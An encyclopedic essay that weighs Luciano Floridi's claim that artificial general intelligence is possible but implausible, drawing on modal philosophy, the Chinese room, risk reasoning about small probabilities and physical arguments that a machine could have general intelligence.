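# Artificial general intelligence: whether it is merely possible or also plausible, and whether worry about superintelligence is premature

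## The claim and the terms it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one, and about whether it makes sense to worry now about what it, or a far more capable successor, might do. One position is that AGI is possible, in the sense that the idea involves no contradiction, but that nothing in science shows how to build it, so fear of superintelligent machines is premature at best.

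The philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, gave this position its best-known form. He wrote in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), an essay in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He repeated the claim for general readers in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, published in the magazine Aeon in May 2016, and again in an expanded article, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). By "true AI" he means the thinking machines of fiction, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Samantha in *Her*, and not devices like his robot vacuum cleaner.

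Floridi was answering an old conjecture that had recently gained famous supporters. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human being, including the design of machines. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the worry about such machines at length, and Floridi's 2022 article lists it among the works that popularised it. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Bill Gates agreed in 2015 that superintelligence would become a concern, but only some decades after machines had begun to take over jobs.

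Stripped of its jokes, Floridi's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. True AI is logically possible. Nobody contradicts themselves by supposing that it exists.
2. Nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about how their own brains and intelligence work.
3. So true AI is utterly implausible.
4. The mere possibility of something is no ground for concern about it.
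5. Concern about superintelligence also draws attention away from real harms, such as poverty, environmental disaster and the misuse of ordinary digital technology.

Each step can fail separately. If someone found a contradiction in the idea of a thinking machine, step 1 would be false, but Floridi's advice not to worry would be stronger. The claim that nobody knows how to begin describes the current state of knowledge, which can change. Floridi allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that his dismissal stands unless someone points to something in current and foreseeable computer science that makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible. One could also accept that nobody knows how to begin but deny that this makes AGI implausible, because people sometimes build things they do not understand. The principle about mere possibility might be true but would not apply if AGI turned out to be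 more than merely possible. Whether the concern distracts anyone depends on how people direct their attention, so it could be a distraction even if AGI were five years away.

Good accepted something close to step 2. He wrote in the abstract of his 1965 paper that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires more understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. He treated this as a research problem and began to address it with a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. So the premise about ignorance does not by itself lead to Floridi's conclusion.

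### Singularitarians and AItheists

Floridi presents his view as the sensible middle between two "Churches". The Singularitarians, named after the "technological singularity" at which machines overtake people, hold three dogmas: that artificial superintelligence is coming, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. Floridi rejects this view as implausible and, worse, irresponsible.

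Floridi changed his wording of the first dogma. In 2015 he wrote that Singularitarians believed superintelligence was likely in the foreseeable future, and in 2022 that they believe it is "likely or at least not impossible". The looser version covers many people, including Floridi, who grants that true AI is not impossible. His argument also needs to work against someone who thinks superintelligence has a modest chance of arriving this century and deserves some study now, a view that fits neither the caricature nor his own position.

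Floridi calls the disbelievers AItheists. They argue that AI is just computers, computers are just Turing machines, Turing machines only shuffle symbols, and nothing that only shuffles symbols can think, know or be conscious. They conclude that there is no AI and nothing to discuss. Floridi counts the Berkeley philosopher John Searle among them. In a review of one of Floridi's books, Searle took him for a believer in true AI. Floridi calls this nonsense and says he agrees with much of Searle's AItheism. He objects to the AItheists' complacency, because people who regard computers as electric typewriters miss what digital technology has done to privacy, war, science and politics.

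He also complains, following Turing, that both camps are arguing over a question, whether machines can think, that is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But if the question has no clear meaning, it is hard to see how one answer to it could be utterly implausible, as he claims.

Floridi also borrows more from the AItheists than his middle position easily allows. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), a column for the Financial Times, he wrote that a Turing machine has "no understanding, no consciousness, no intuitions". If this is true of every Turing machine, whatever its program, then true AI on a computer is impossible, not just implausible. If it is true only of the machines of 2016, it leaves the future open. The 2022 article says, more carefully, that nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being might emerge from a Turing machine,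 which is step 2 applied to computers instead of brains.

### Turing machines, neural networks and language models

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Given enough time, it can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, so theorists use it to mark the limits of computing. The term "Turing machine" therefore applies equally to a payroll program and a chess champion, and reveals little about the abilities of either.

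A neural network is a program made up mostly of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It consists of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its parameters, adds up the results and passes on a signal. The parameters start out more or less random, and the network is useless until training adjusts them. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and the training procedure measures the error. The procedure then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (backpropagation), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it (gradient descent). It repeats these steps with further examples, often billions of times.

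A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a large neural network that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this initial training, developers train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word and adding it to the text.

People disagree about how much of the resulting ability belongs to the machine. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists the training data, the number and type of layers, the training task, the measures of success and the prompt as human contributions, and credits the machine only with adjusting parameters by gradient descent. He concludes that general intelligence may be achievable but will need inventions that nobody has made yet, which is similar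 to Floridi's step 2 but more technical. But that adjustment produces a lot, including the rules by which a language model translates a sentence, which no programmer writes down. So "knowing how to engineer" an ability can mean knowing how the finished thing works, or only knowing how to set up a process that produces it, and Floridi's premise is much easier to defend in the first sense.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

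Narrow AI is a system built for one task or family of tasks, such as a chess program. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes in its table of terms that some writers call it "weak AI". Searle uses that phrase for something else.

The ambition to build artificial general intelligence is older than the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have since multiplied, and they differ mainly over which tasks count and which people set the standard. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that act with great autonomy and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten equally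 weighted abilities. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. The level closest to what most people have meant by the term is "Competent AGI", which performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but does not have to do physical work.

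Whether AGI already exists can depend on these choices. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, then a leading model, a score of 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. In February 2026 four researchers argued in *Nature* that by reasonable standards generally intelligent systems had already arrived, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Models had improved in those few months, but not enough to explain the gap between the two verdicts; the two groups used different standards. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general either. That may be a good reason to dislike the name, but it does not address whether a machine could do what people do.

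A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. This is close to Bostrom's definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. Breadth matters as much as level of performance. Morris and colleagues rate the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms every human.

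These definitions concern performance. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system accomplishes, not how, and Morris and colleagues state that AGI need not be conscious or understand things as people do.

### Strong AI and the Chinese room

Strong AI is a different idea. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the name to the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, meaning that it understands and has other mental states in the same sense that a person does. He used "weak AI" for the modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he did not dispute.

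Searle offered a thought experiment against strong AI. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook, copies out the symbols it prescribes, and passes them back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

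The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only a component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block reply that such a man would have two minds, and that the English speaker's ignorance does not prove that the Chinese speaker fails to understand. Others concede the point about the room but think that a robot with cameras and limbs could attach meanings to its symbols. The dispute has gone on for more than forty years.

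This report doesn't need to settle the debate over Searle's Chinese room argument, because the argument concerns understanding rather than ability. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers would think as well. He denies only that running a program could be enough by itself to produce thought.

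Suppose a law firm installs a program as an assistant. It reads a lease dispute in Chinese, notices that a page is missing and asks for it, drafts the reply, and learns the firm's accounting software from the manual. Testers find that it also matches the median skilled adult on most other cognitive tasks. It is a Competent AGI by Morris and colleagues' definition. But if the man in Searle's room followed the same program by hand, with unlimited paper and time, he would produce the same letters without understanding any of the Chinese. So if Searle is right, the program is not strong AI. Its effect on the lease dispute is the same whether or not he is right.

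A program could also be strong AI without being general. Searle's original target was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger and gets it burnt. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understood the stories. If they had been right, it would have been strong AI but far from general.

Floridi's 2022 article treats AGI and strong AI as the same thing, giving both as names for true AI. This is easy to miss because his film examples, HAL and Samantha, have both wide abilities and an inner life. But Good and Bostrom fear what a machine could do, and it could do those things without an inner life. Floridi's remarks about consciousness and understanding therefore count, at most, against strong AI. To answer Good and Bostrom, he has to show that a machine with AGI's abilities is implausible. That argument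 has to rest on our not knowing how to produce general ability, whether or not anyone can explain a mind.

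## Kinds of possibility, and what "plausible" adds

Floridi grants that AGI is logically possible but denies that it is plausible. A proposal can be logically possible and still fall short of plausible in several ways. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, a paper on how to judge scenarios about new technology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann orders the steps: logically possible, physically possible, technically possible, feasible, plausible, probable and actual. Up to plausible, each step keeps the earlier conditions and adds another.

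### Nordmann's ordering

Something is logically possible if supposing it involves no contradiction. A perpetual motion machine, time travel and a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan are all logically possible, but a circle with corners is not. We can check this by reasoning about what the supposition means, without doing experiments.

To be physically possible, a thing must also be compatible with the laws of nature. This rules out the perpetual motion machine, but Nordmann still counts time travel and the mountain of gold as possible. Reasoning alone is no longer enough to decide what is possible, because people had to discover these laws by observation and experiment.

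To be technically possible, something must also be achievable under the conditions on this planet and within the limits of human capability. A mountain of gold is not technically possible, because all the gold ever mined would fit in a cube a little over 20 metres on a side. Time travel is not technically possible either, but the hydrogen economy, in which hydrogen would replace oil and gas as a fuel, is.

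A feasible proposal must also achieve its own purpose and fit a particular world, with its infrastructure, money, time, laws and public attitudes, so judging feasibility requires knowing the state of that world. A tunnel under the Atlantic fails these tests, and so does breeding people for their organs. Nordmann also excludes the hydrogen economy for as long as providing hydrogen takes more energy than people can extract from it. This last example is questionable. Splitting water always takes at least as much energy as burning the hydrogen gives back, but hydrogen can still be useful for storing energy, just as a battery is useful even though charging it takes more energy than it returns. Nordmann expects such disputes, because people disagree about how far they may assume that the world will adjust to a technology, and therefore about what is feasible.

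A plausible scenario is feasible and also credible, meaning that "if it actually came about we should not be terribly surprised". Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once ran them, but nobody expects them to return as public transport. Once a scenario is plausible, people can give it a probability, and it counts as probable if that probability is high enough. The actual is whatever is or was the case. Nordmann adds that this includes much that seemed improbable or even implausible beforehand, but nothing impossible.

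He associates three kinds of reasoning with the ordering. Deduction tests for contradictions. Abduction, further along, constructs an intelligible scenario for how something could come about. Induction from experience supports judgements of what is probable. Finding no contradiction in AGI therefore does not begin to show that it is feasible, nor is the idea shown to be contradictory if someone can't construct a scenario for building it.

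Ordinary speech doesn't mark these differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot" that are true for different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. People also cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, but only because nobody has built a plane that fast.

### What imagining a thing proves

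Nordmann describes the logically possible as "anything that is imaginable". Philosophers who study possibility are warier of imagination. The ancient Greeks called Venus Phosphorus in the morning and Hesperus in the evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) explains that someone who does not know these are the same planet can easily conceive of one existing without the other. But Hesperus could not exist without Phosphorus, because both are Venus. Someone who has never studied chemistry may likewise find nothing wrong with the idea of water without hydrogen.

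The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two senses of "conceivable". A claim is negatively conceivable if reasoning alone cannot rule it out, which often shows only that we lack the relevant facts. It is positively conceivable if we can construct a coherent scenario detailed enough to verify it. Chalmers argues that positive conceivability guarantees a form of possibility, but only for an ideal reasoner, free of all cognitive limits. Stephen Yablo, another philosopher, compares imagining a situation to seeing something, because it gives some reason for belief, which further facts can overturn.

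The level of detail in which we imagine something matters a great deal. In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote Peter van Inwagen's example of transparent iron. One can picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up a chunk of something like glass to a cheering crowd. Van Inwagen replies that this is not yet imagining a world with transparent iron, which would require imagining the metal's structure in the detail that a physicist would need to explain it. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reject his argument for general scepticism, partly because it assumes that possible worlds exist, but they defend a weaker thesis that supports the same caution about method.

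HAL 9000 is a similar case. *2001* gives the machine a red lens and a calm voice but leaves out everything that would make it work, so the film is hardly evidence that such a machine is possible. Floridi's own concession is of the negative kind, since he says only that there is no contradiction "as far as we know". Sceptics face the same problem. A person who cannot picture how a program could produce general intelligence may also be ignorant of how it would work, so evidence about what physics allows has to come from somewhere other than the imagination.

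### Where Floridi's analogies fall

Floridi uses a series of comparisons to show how little follows from saying that superintelligence "could" develop. He treats two of them as serious. In one, someone who already feels unwell says "I could be sick tomorrow", and in the other, someone who lives in Japan says "an earthquake could happen". Both are plausible, and illness at least is fairly probable. People know roughly how illnesses and earthquakes happen, and both have many precedents.

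On the other side he puts several cases that he treats as much the same. They fail at different points.

"I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being" adapts an old story about the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi. Under ordinary biology this is physically impossible, because a butterfly's brain could not dream a human life. But the dreamer might have dreamt the biology too, so no evidence could settle the question. The butterfly supposition is at most what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* calls an epistemic possibility, something that may be true given what one knows. People can reasonably ignore a supposition that no evidence could bear on. AGI is different, because research in computer science could count for or against it.

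An unknown relative could have just died and left you $10 million. Rich relatives exist, and people occasionally inherit from someone they never met, so this is feasible and not just logically possible. It is also improbable, so it is sensible to leave the money out of your budget but still open a solicitor's letter if one arrives.

Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. When he wrote about it in 1952, nobody could have put a teapot there. In 2018 SpaceX sent a car into orbit around the Sun, so the teapot is now technically possible and probably feasible. It is still silly to believe in it, because there is no reason to think anybody has launched one. Russell's argument about the burden of proof works well against someone who says that superintelligence deserves belief because nobody has disproved it, but it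 has little bearing on whether engineers could build one if they tried.

Floridi says that true AI is possible in the way that a calculation longer than the life of the universe is possible, and that "it is not going to happen". For example, a 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about 10^59 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The search involves no contradiction and is easy to describe, but no one will ever finish it.

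This last comparison comes closest to justifying Floridi's "not now, not never" because someone can count the steps. Even then, the count rules out only one method, and a cleverer one might be shorter. Floridi has no such count for AGI, and not knowing a method is very different from knowing one that would take impossibly many steps. He also gives the example that you might be the first immortal human, where every precedent is against you. But precedent is weaker evidence against an invention, since every invention lacks a precedent until someone makes it.

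When Floridi calls true AI "utterly implausible", he could mean that the laws of nature forbid it, that it would take more resources than we could ever obtain, that no one yet knows how to make it, or just that there is no good reason to expect it. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the first two would support saying that true AI will never exist.

### Plausibility and probability

A fire in your house this year is improbable but plausible. People know how houses burn, and insurers can estimate the probability. In Nordmann's ordering, risk analysts first ask whether a harm is plausible and only then how likely it is, and they may find it too unlikely to worry about.

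Climate science offers an example of an outcome that may be a realistic possibility despite being very unlikely. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it "highly unlikely" that the Atlantic gulf stream would be overturned this century. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, argues that this is probably still a realistic possibility, and that it would do major harm. He thinks governments planning ahead often benefit more from knowing which very harmful outcomes are realistic than from having a precise likelihood for each.

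It is harder to say what makes a scenario plausible. *Understanding "plausibility"*, a paper on scenarios for governing new technologies, finds no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. Nordmann's own definition requires that people can imagine the scenario "with some facility". This brings back the problem of relying on imagination, since decades of films have made rebellious robots very easy to imagine without providing any evidence for them. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) instead requires enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable".

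Hopster says, more specifically, that a realistic possibility must fit everything people already know and also have some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism that could produce it or a historical precedent. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Danaher, of a future society in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Nothing people know strictly excludes such a society, but nothing supports it either, so it is not a realistic possibility. Floridi is asking for this kind of support when he demands that someone point to something in computer science. His demand is fair, and it is a better test than asking how surprised people would be.

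Forecasts often involve two judgements of plausibility, hence the "squared" in Nordmann's title. One is whether the imagined situation could come about, and the other is whether the predicted consequences would follow. If people could read minds, the police might well arrest criminals before they committed their crimes, but it may not be plausible that people will ever read minds. Floridi makes the same point about superintelligence. He agrees that humanity would be in deep trouble if it appeared, but adds that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. A convincing account of what a superintelligence would do therefore doesn't help show that there will be one, though it does affect how much it matters whether there will be.

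### Large stakes and small chances

Nordmann does not think high stakes make an implausible scenario worth discussing. He accepts that risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so that a small chance of a disaster can count for as much as a large chance of a minor accident. But he denies that plausibility can be multiplied by the size of a harm in the same way. His example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. He writes that this "remains simply implausible and has not proven worthy of sustained discussion".

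In fact it received years of discussion. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could produce black holes, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, acknowledged that it needed to do more safety work, and in 2003 its study group concluded that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Critics asked what would happen if they did not. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) answered that cosmic rays had been causing higher-energy collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. It concluded that microscopic black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

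The verdict stayed the same, but the reasons for it changed. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes the 2008 review as retreating almost entirely to the cosmic-ray argument, and notes that the review's wording went well beyond the physics paper it relied on. The collider began colliding protons in 2009 and has done no harm. Nordmann was right that the scenario was implausible. But physicists had good grounds for saying so because they had studied it, so its implausibility doesn't show that the study was unnecessary.

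Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same collider to argue that small probabilities need special care. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the full probability is

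P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the original one in a billion. For a disaster that would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500. If the argument instead concludes that something is impossible, the first term is zero, but the second remains.

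A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in the top journals. They also describe a safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York, in which a gap was discovered after the machine had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny.

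The same arithmetic applies to Floridi's argument. Suppose the argument, if sound, rules out superintelligence this century. A reader who is 90% sure that it is sound, and who would put the chance of superintelligence this century at 10% if it were not, should put the overall chance at 1%. These numbers are invented, and someone more confident in Floridi would get a lower figure. But to get down to one in a million, with the same 10%, the reader would have to be 99.999% sure that the argument is sound, and few arguments in philosophy deserve that much confidence.

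In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) turns the expected-value view into a rule for public debate. The worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He concludes that anyone who wants to set the concern aside has a much heavier burden of proof than someone who wants to examine it.

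One worry is that this rule would justify almost any precaution. Floridi says that by the logic of "better safe than sorry", people should always carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, and that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This will not satisfy Floridi, because he distrusts expert predictions and can list some that were badly wrong.

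Ord and colleagues give a better answer when they consider the objection that their method would forbid someone to drop a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if the person holds on to the pencil, and the two tiny risks cancel out. The same reasoning applies to the vampire. So even the expected-value view needs some notion of plausibility to identify which small probabilities give a reason to choose one action over another. Nordmann is right that the size of the harm alone cannot identify them. But it is the mechanism that has to be plausible, and a mechanism can be plausible even when its result is very unlikely. If there is a plausible mechanism for AGI, a low probability is not enough to dismiss it.

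### Judgements that carry a date

Logical possibility does not change over time, so if a thinking machine involves no contradiction now, it involved none in 1850. As far as anyone knows, the laws of nature do not change either, though beliefs about them do, as the theorists' work on black holes in 2001 showed.

Feasibility and plausibility do change, because they depend on a particular world at a particular time. Hopster defines a real possibility as something that could develop from the state of the world at a given moment. As the world changes, a far-fetched possibility can become a near one, or the reverse. In 1910 no aeroplane could fly nonstop across the Atlantic, but in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland. Horse-drawn buses have gone from a near possibility to a far-fetched one.

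A colleague once told Floridi that people should take the singularity very seriously because they had wrongly thought flight impossible. Floridi replied that one could say the same of immortality. He is right, since some things becoming feasible does not show that any other thing will. Hopster's test gives the same result, because the history of flight provides no mechanism for AGI.

But Floridi's own conclusion has the opposite problem. In 2015 he based it on the best scientific knowledge "today". By 2022 he criticized experts for hiding behind a timid "not yet" and insisted on "not now, not never", although he still added "to the best of our knowledge". Ignorance of how to begin can support "not now", but to support "never" he would need a reason to think that the ignorance is permanent, such as a law of nature that forbids the machine or a proof that building it would take impossible resources.

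## Arguments that a machine could have general intelligence

Floridi would need a law of nature or a proof to support "never". Several philosophers and physicists think the laws of nature allow a machine with general intelligence, which is a stronger claim than that the idea involves no contradiction. Their conclusions differ. An argument might show that some artefact could be intelligent without showing that a computer could, or that a suitable program exists without showing that anybody could find it.

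### The existence argument

The simplest argument starts from the fact that intelligent things already exist.

1. The human brain is a physical system that works according to the laws of nature.
2. The human brain produces general intelligence.
3. So the laws of nature permit a physical system with general intelligence.
4. What a physical system can do depends on its structure, not on whether people made it.
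5. So the laws of nature permit an artefact with general intelligence.

Step 3 follows because whatever is actual is possible. Nobody has to imagine the thing in detail, as they would with van Inwagen's transparent iron, because billions of working examples exist. Step 4 is hard to deny. Physics gives no reason to expect that a brain assembled to match a natural one atom for atom would behave differently.

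Even Searle wrote in his Chinese room paper that a man-made machine could obviously think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons and dendrites. He thought that a different chemistry might also work, but that only investigation could settle this, just as only investigation could settle whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

Rejecting step 1 requires believing that something non-physical helps to produce intelligent behaviour. Believing that consciousness is non-physical is not enough if the behaviour still has physical causes. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for the stronger form that this objection needs, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*,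 argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, but as strict materialists they still accept step 1.

The argument establishes only physical possibility, which is a weak claim in Nordmann's ordering. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is also physically possible. For AGI, the obstacle is knowing how to arrange the materials rather than obtaining them, since a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, consists of common elements and runs on about 20 watts. The argument also doesn't show that a computer could have general intelligence. All five steps would still be true if only living cells could produce it, and people might then have to grow an AGI from cells.

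### From rote calculation to physics

People who argue that a machine could have general intelligence often cite the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity, as in long multiplication.

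The Church-Turing thesis is a claim about what a clerk can calculate by rote. It implies nothing about brains, which, like machines, might do things that no clerk could do by rote. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary "accelerating Turing machine", which completes each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes a second, the machine completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could therefore find out whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can always do. Presumably nobody could build one, but the reason would have to come from physics, because the thesis does not rule it out.

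In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the most prominent arguments that use the Church–Turing thesis to support computationalism, the view that inner computations explain our mental abilities. He concluded that these arguments are unsound and that computationalism is an empirical hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. "Finite means" requires, roughly, that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a finite rule. The simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the original, even statistically.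 This proposal is now commonly called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. An approximate version of it is enough to support a short argument that a machine could have general intelligence.

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. A close enough simulation of an intelligent brain would respond to the world as an intelligent brain does.
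4. So some computer program would have general intelligence.

A simulated pocket calculator gives real answers, although a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Intelligence seems more like calculation than like rain, so the rainstorm example seems a weak objection to step 3. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) similarly argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that an emulation of something that processes information can be the real thing. AGI is defined by performance, so the simulated brain could qualify even if, as Searle would argue, it understood nothing.

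Step 2 is more doubtful. Deutsch presented his principle as an empirical claim, comparable to the conservation of energy. A well-tested theory that contradicted it would refute it, though no single experiment could. He saw no logical reason why nature had to obey it. An ordinary Turing machine can't satisfy his strict version of the principle if physics is classical, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. He therefore designed a universal quantum computer and argued that it could satisfy the principle, given what physicists know about how real things interact.

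Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, gives a version of the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process. His version allows the simulation to be approximate but requires that a quantum computer can do it efficiently. He reported that nobody had deduced even this version from the laws of physics, partly because not all the laws are known. Physicists had worked out how a quantum computer could efficiently simulate simple versions of the theories that describe particles. They did not know whether computers could simulate processes that probably involve quantum gravity, such as the evaporation of a black hole.

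An ordinary computer could also run the simulation, but perhaps not in any reasonable time. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, notes that ordinary computers can simulate quantum ones if one ignores the exponential resources required. Writing down a general quantum state of 300 particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^300 (about 10^90) numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If intelligence depended on the quantum details of every particle in the brain, running the program on an ordinary computer would be even less feasible than trying every 256-bit encryption key.

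The simulation argument therefore implies that it is physically possible for a *computer* to have general intelligence, which the existence argument does not. It would support feasibility only if a much coarser simulation were enough, such as one of cells and their connections.

### Possible, with the main idea missing

In "Creative Blocks", an Aeon essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch himself argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate the behavior of any physical object in arbitrarily fine detail. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

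He blamed philosophy for this, not computer science or neuroscience. In his view, people are special because they create new explanations by making conjectures and criticising them, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. Until somebody understands how this works, he argued, nobody can guess what an AGI program would have to do. Ten years later, in TNO's interview *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he still called AI and AGI almost opposites. He said an AI has to do what its programmers tell it to, but people, especially creative ones, are fundamentally disobedient.

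Deutsch accepted Floridi's premise that nobody knows how to begin, but did not conclude that AGI will never happen. He thought that a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. He reasoned that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA must contain the information for achieving it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those differences modify a brain that already works, and in 2012 nobody could write a program with a chimpanzee's intelligence either. At most, the small number of differences suggests that the last step from ape to human was short.

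Deutsch was also too confident when he wrote in the essay that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. Three years later, Nielsen described this as something physicists still hoped to prove.

### The brain's equations and starting state

Landgrebe and Smith reject the simulation argument. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system changes over a time t according to

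U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. Anyone who has H and the starting state can in principle work out the state at any later time. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can obtain either for a brain. It contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so the calculation would have to include those too. They also object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature.

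If Deutsch's principle is false, the simulation argument may not show even that AGI is possible in principle. But the principle would have to fail for brains, which are very different from black holes. Even then, the existence argument would still hold because it does not use the principle, though AGI might have to be something other than a computer.

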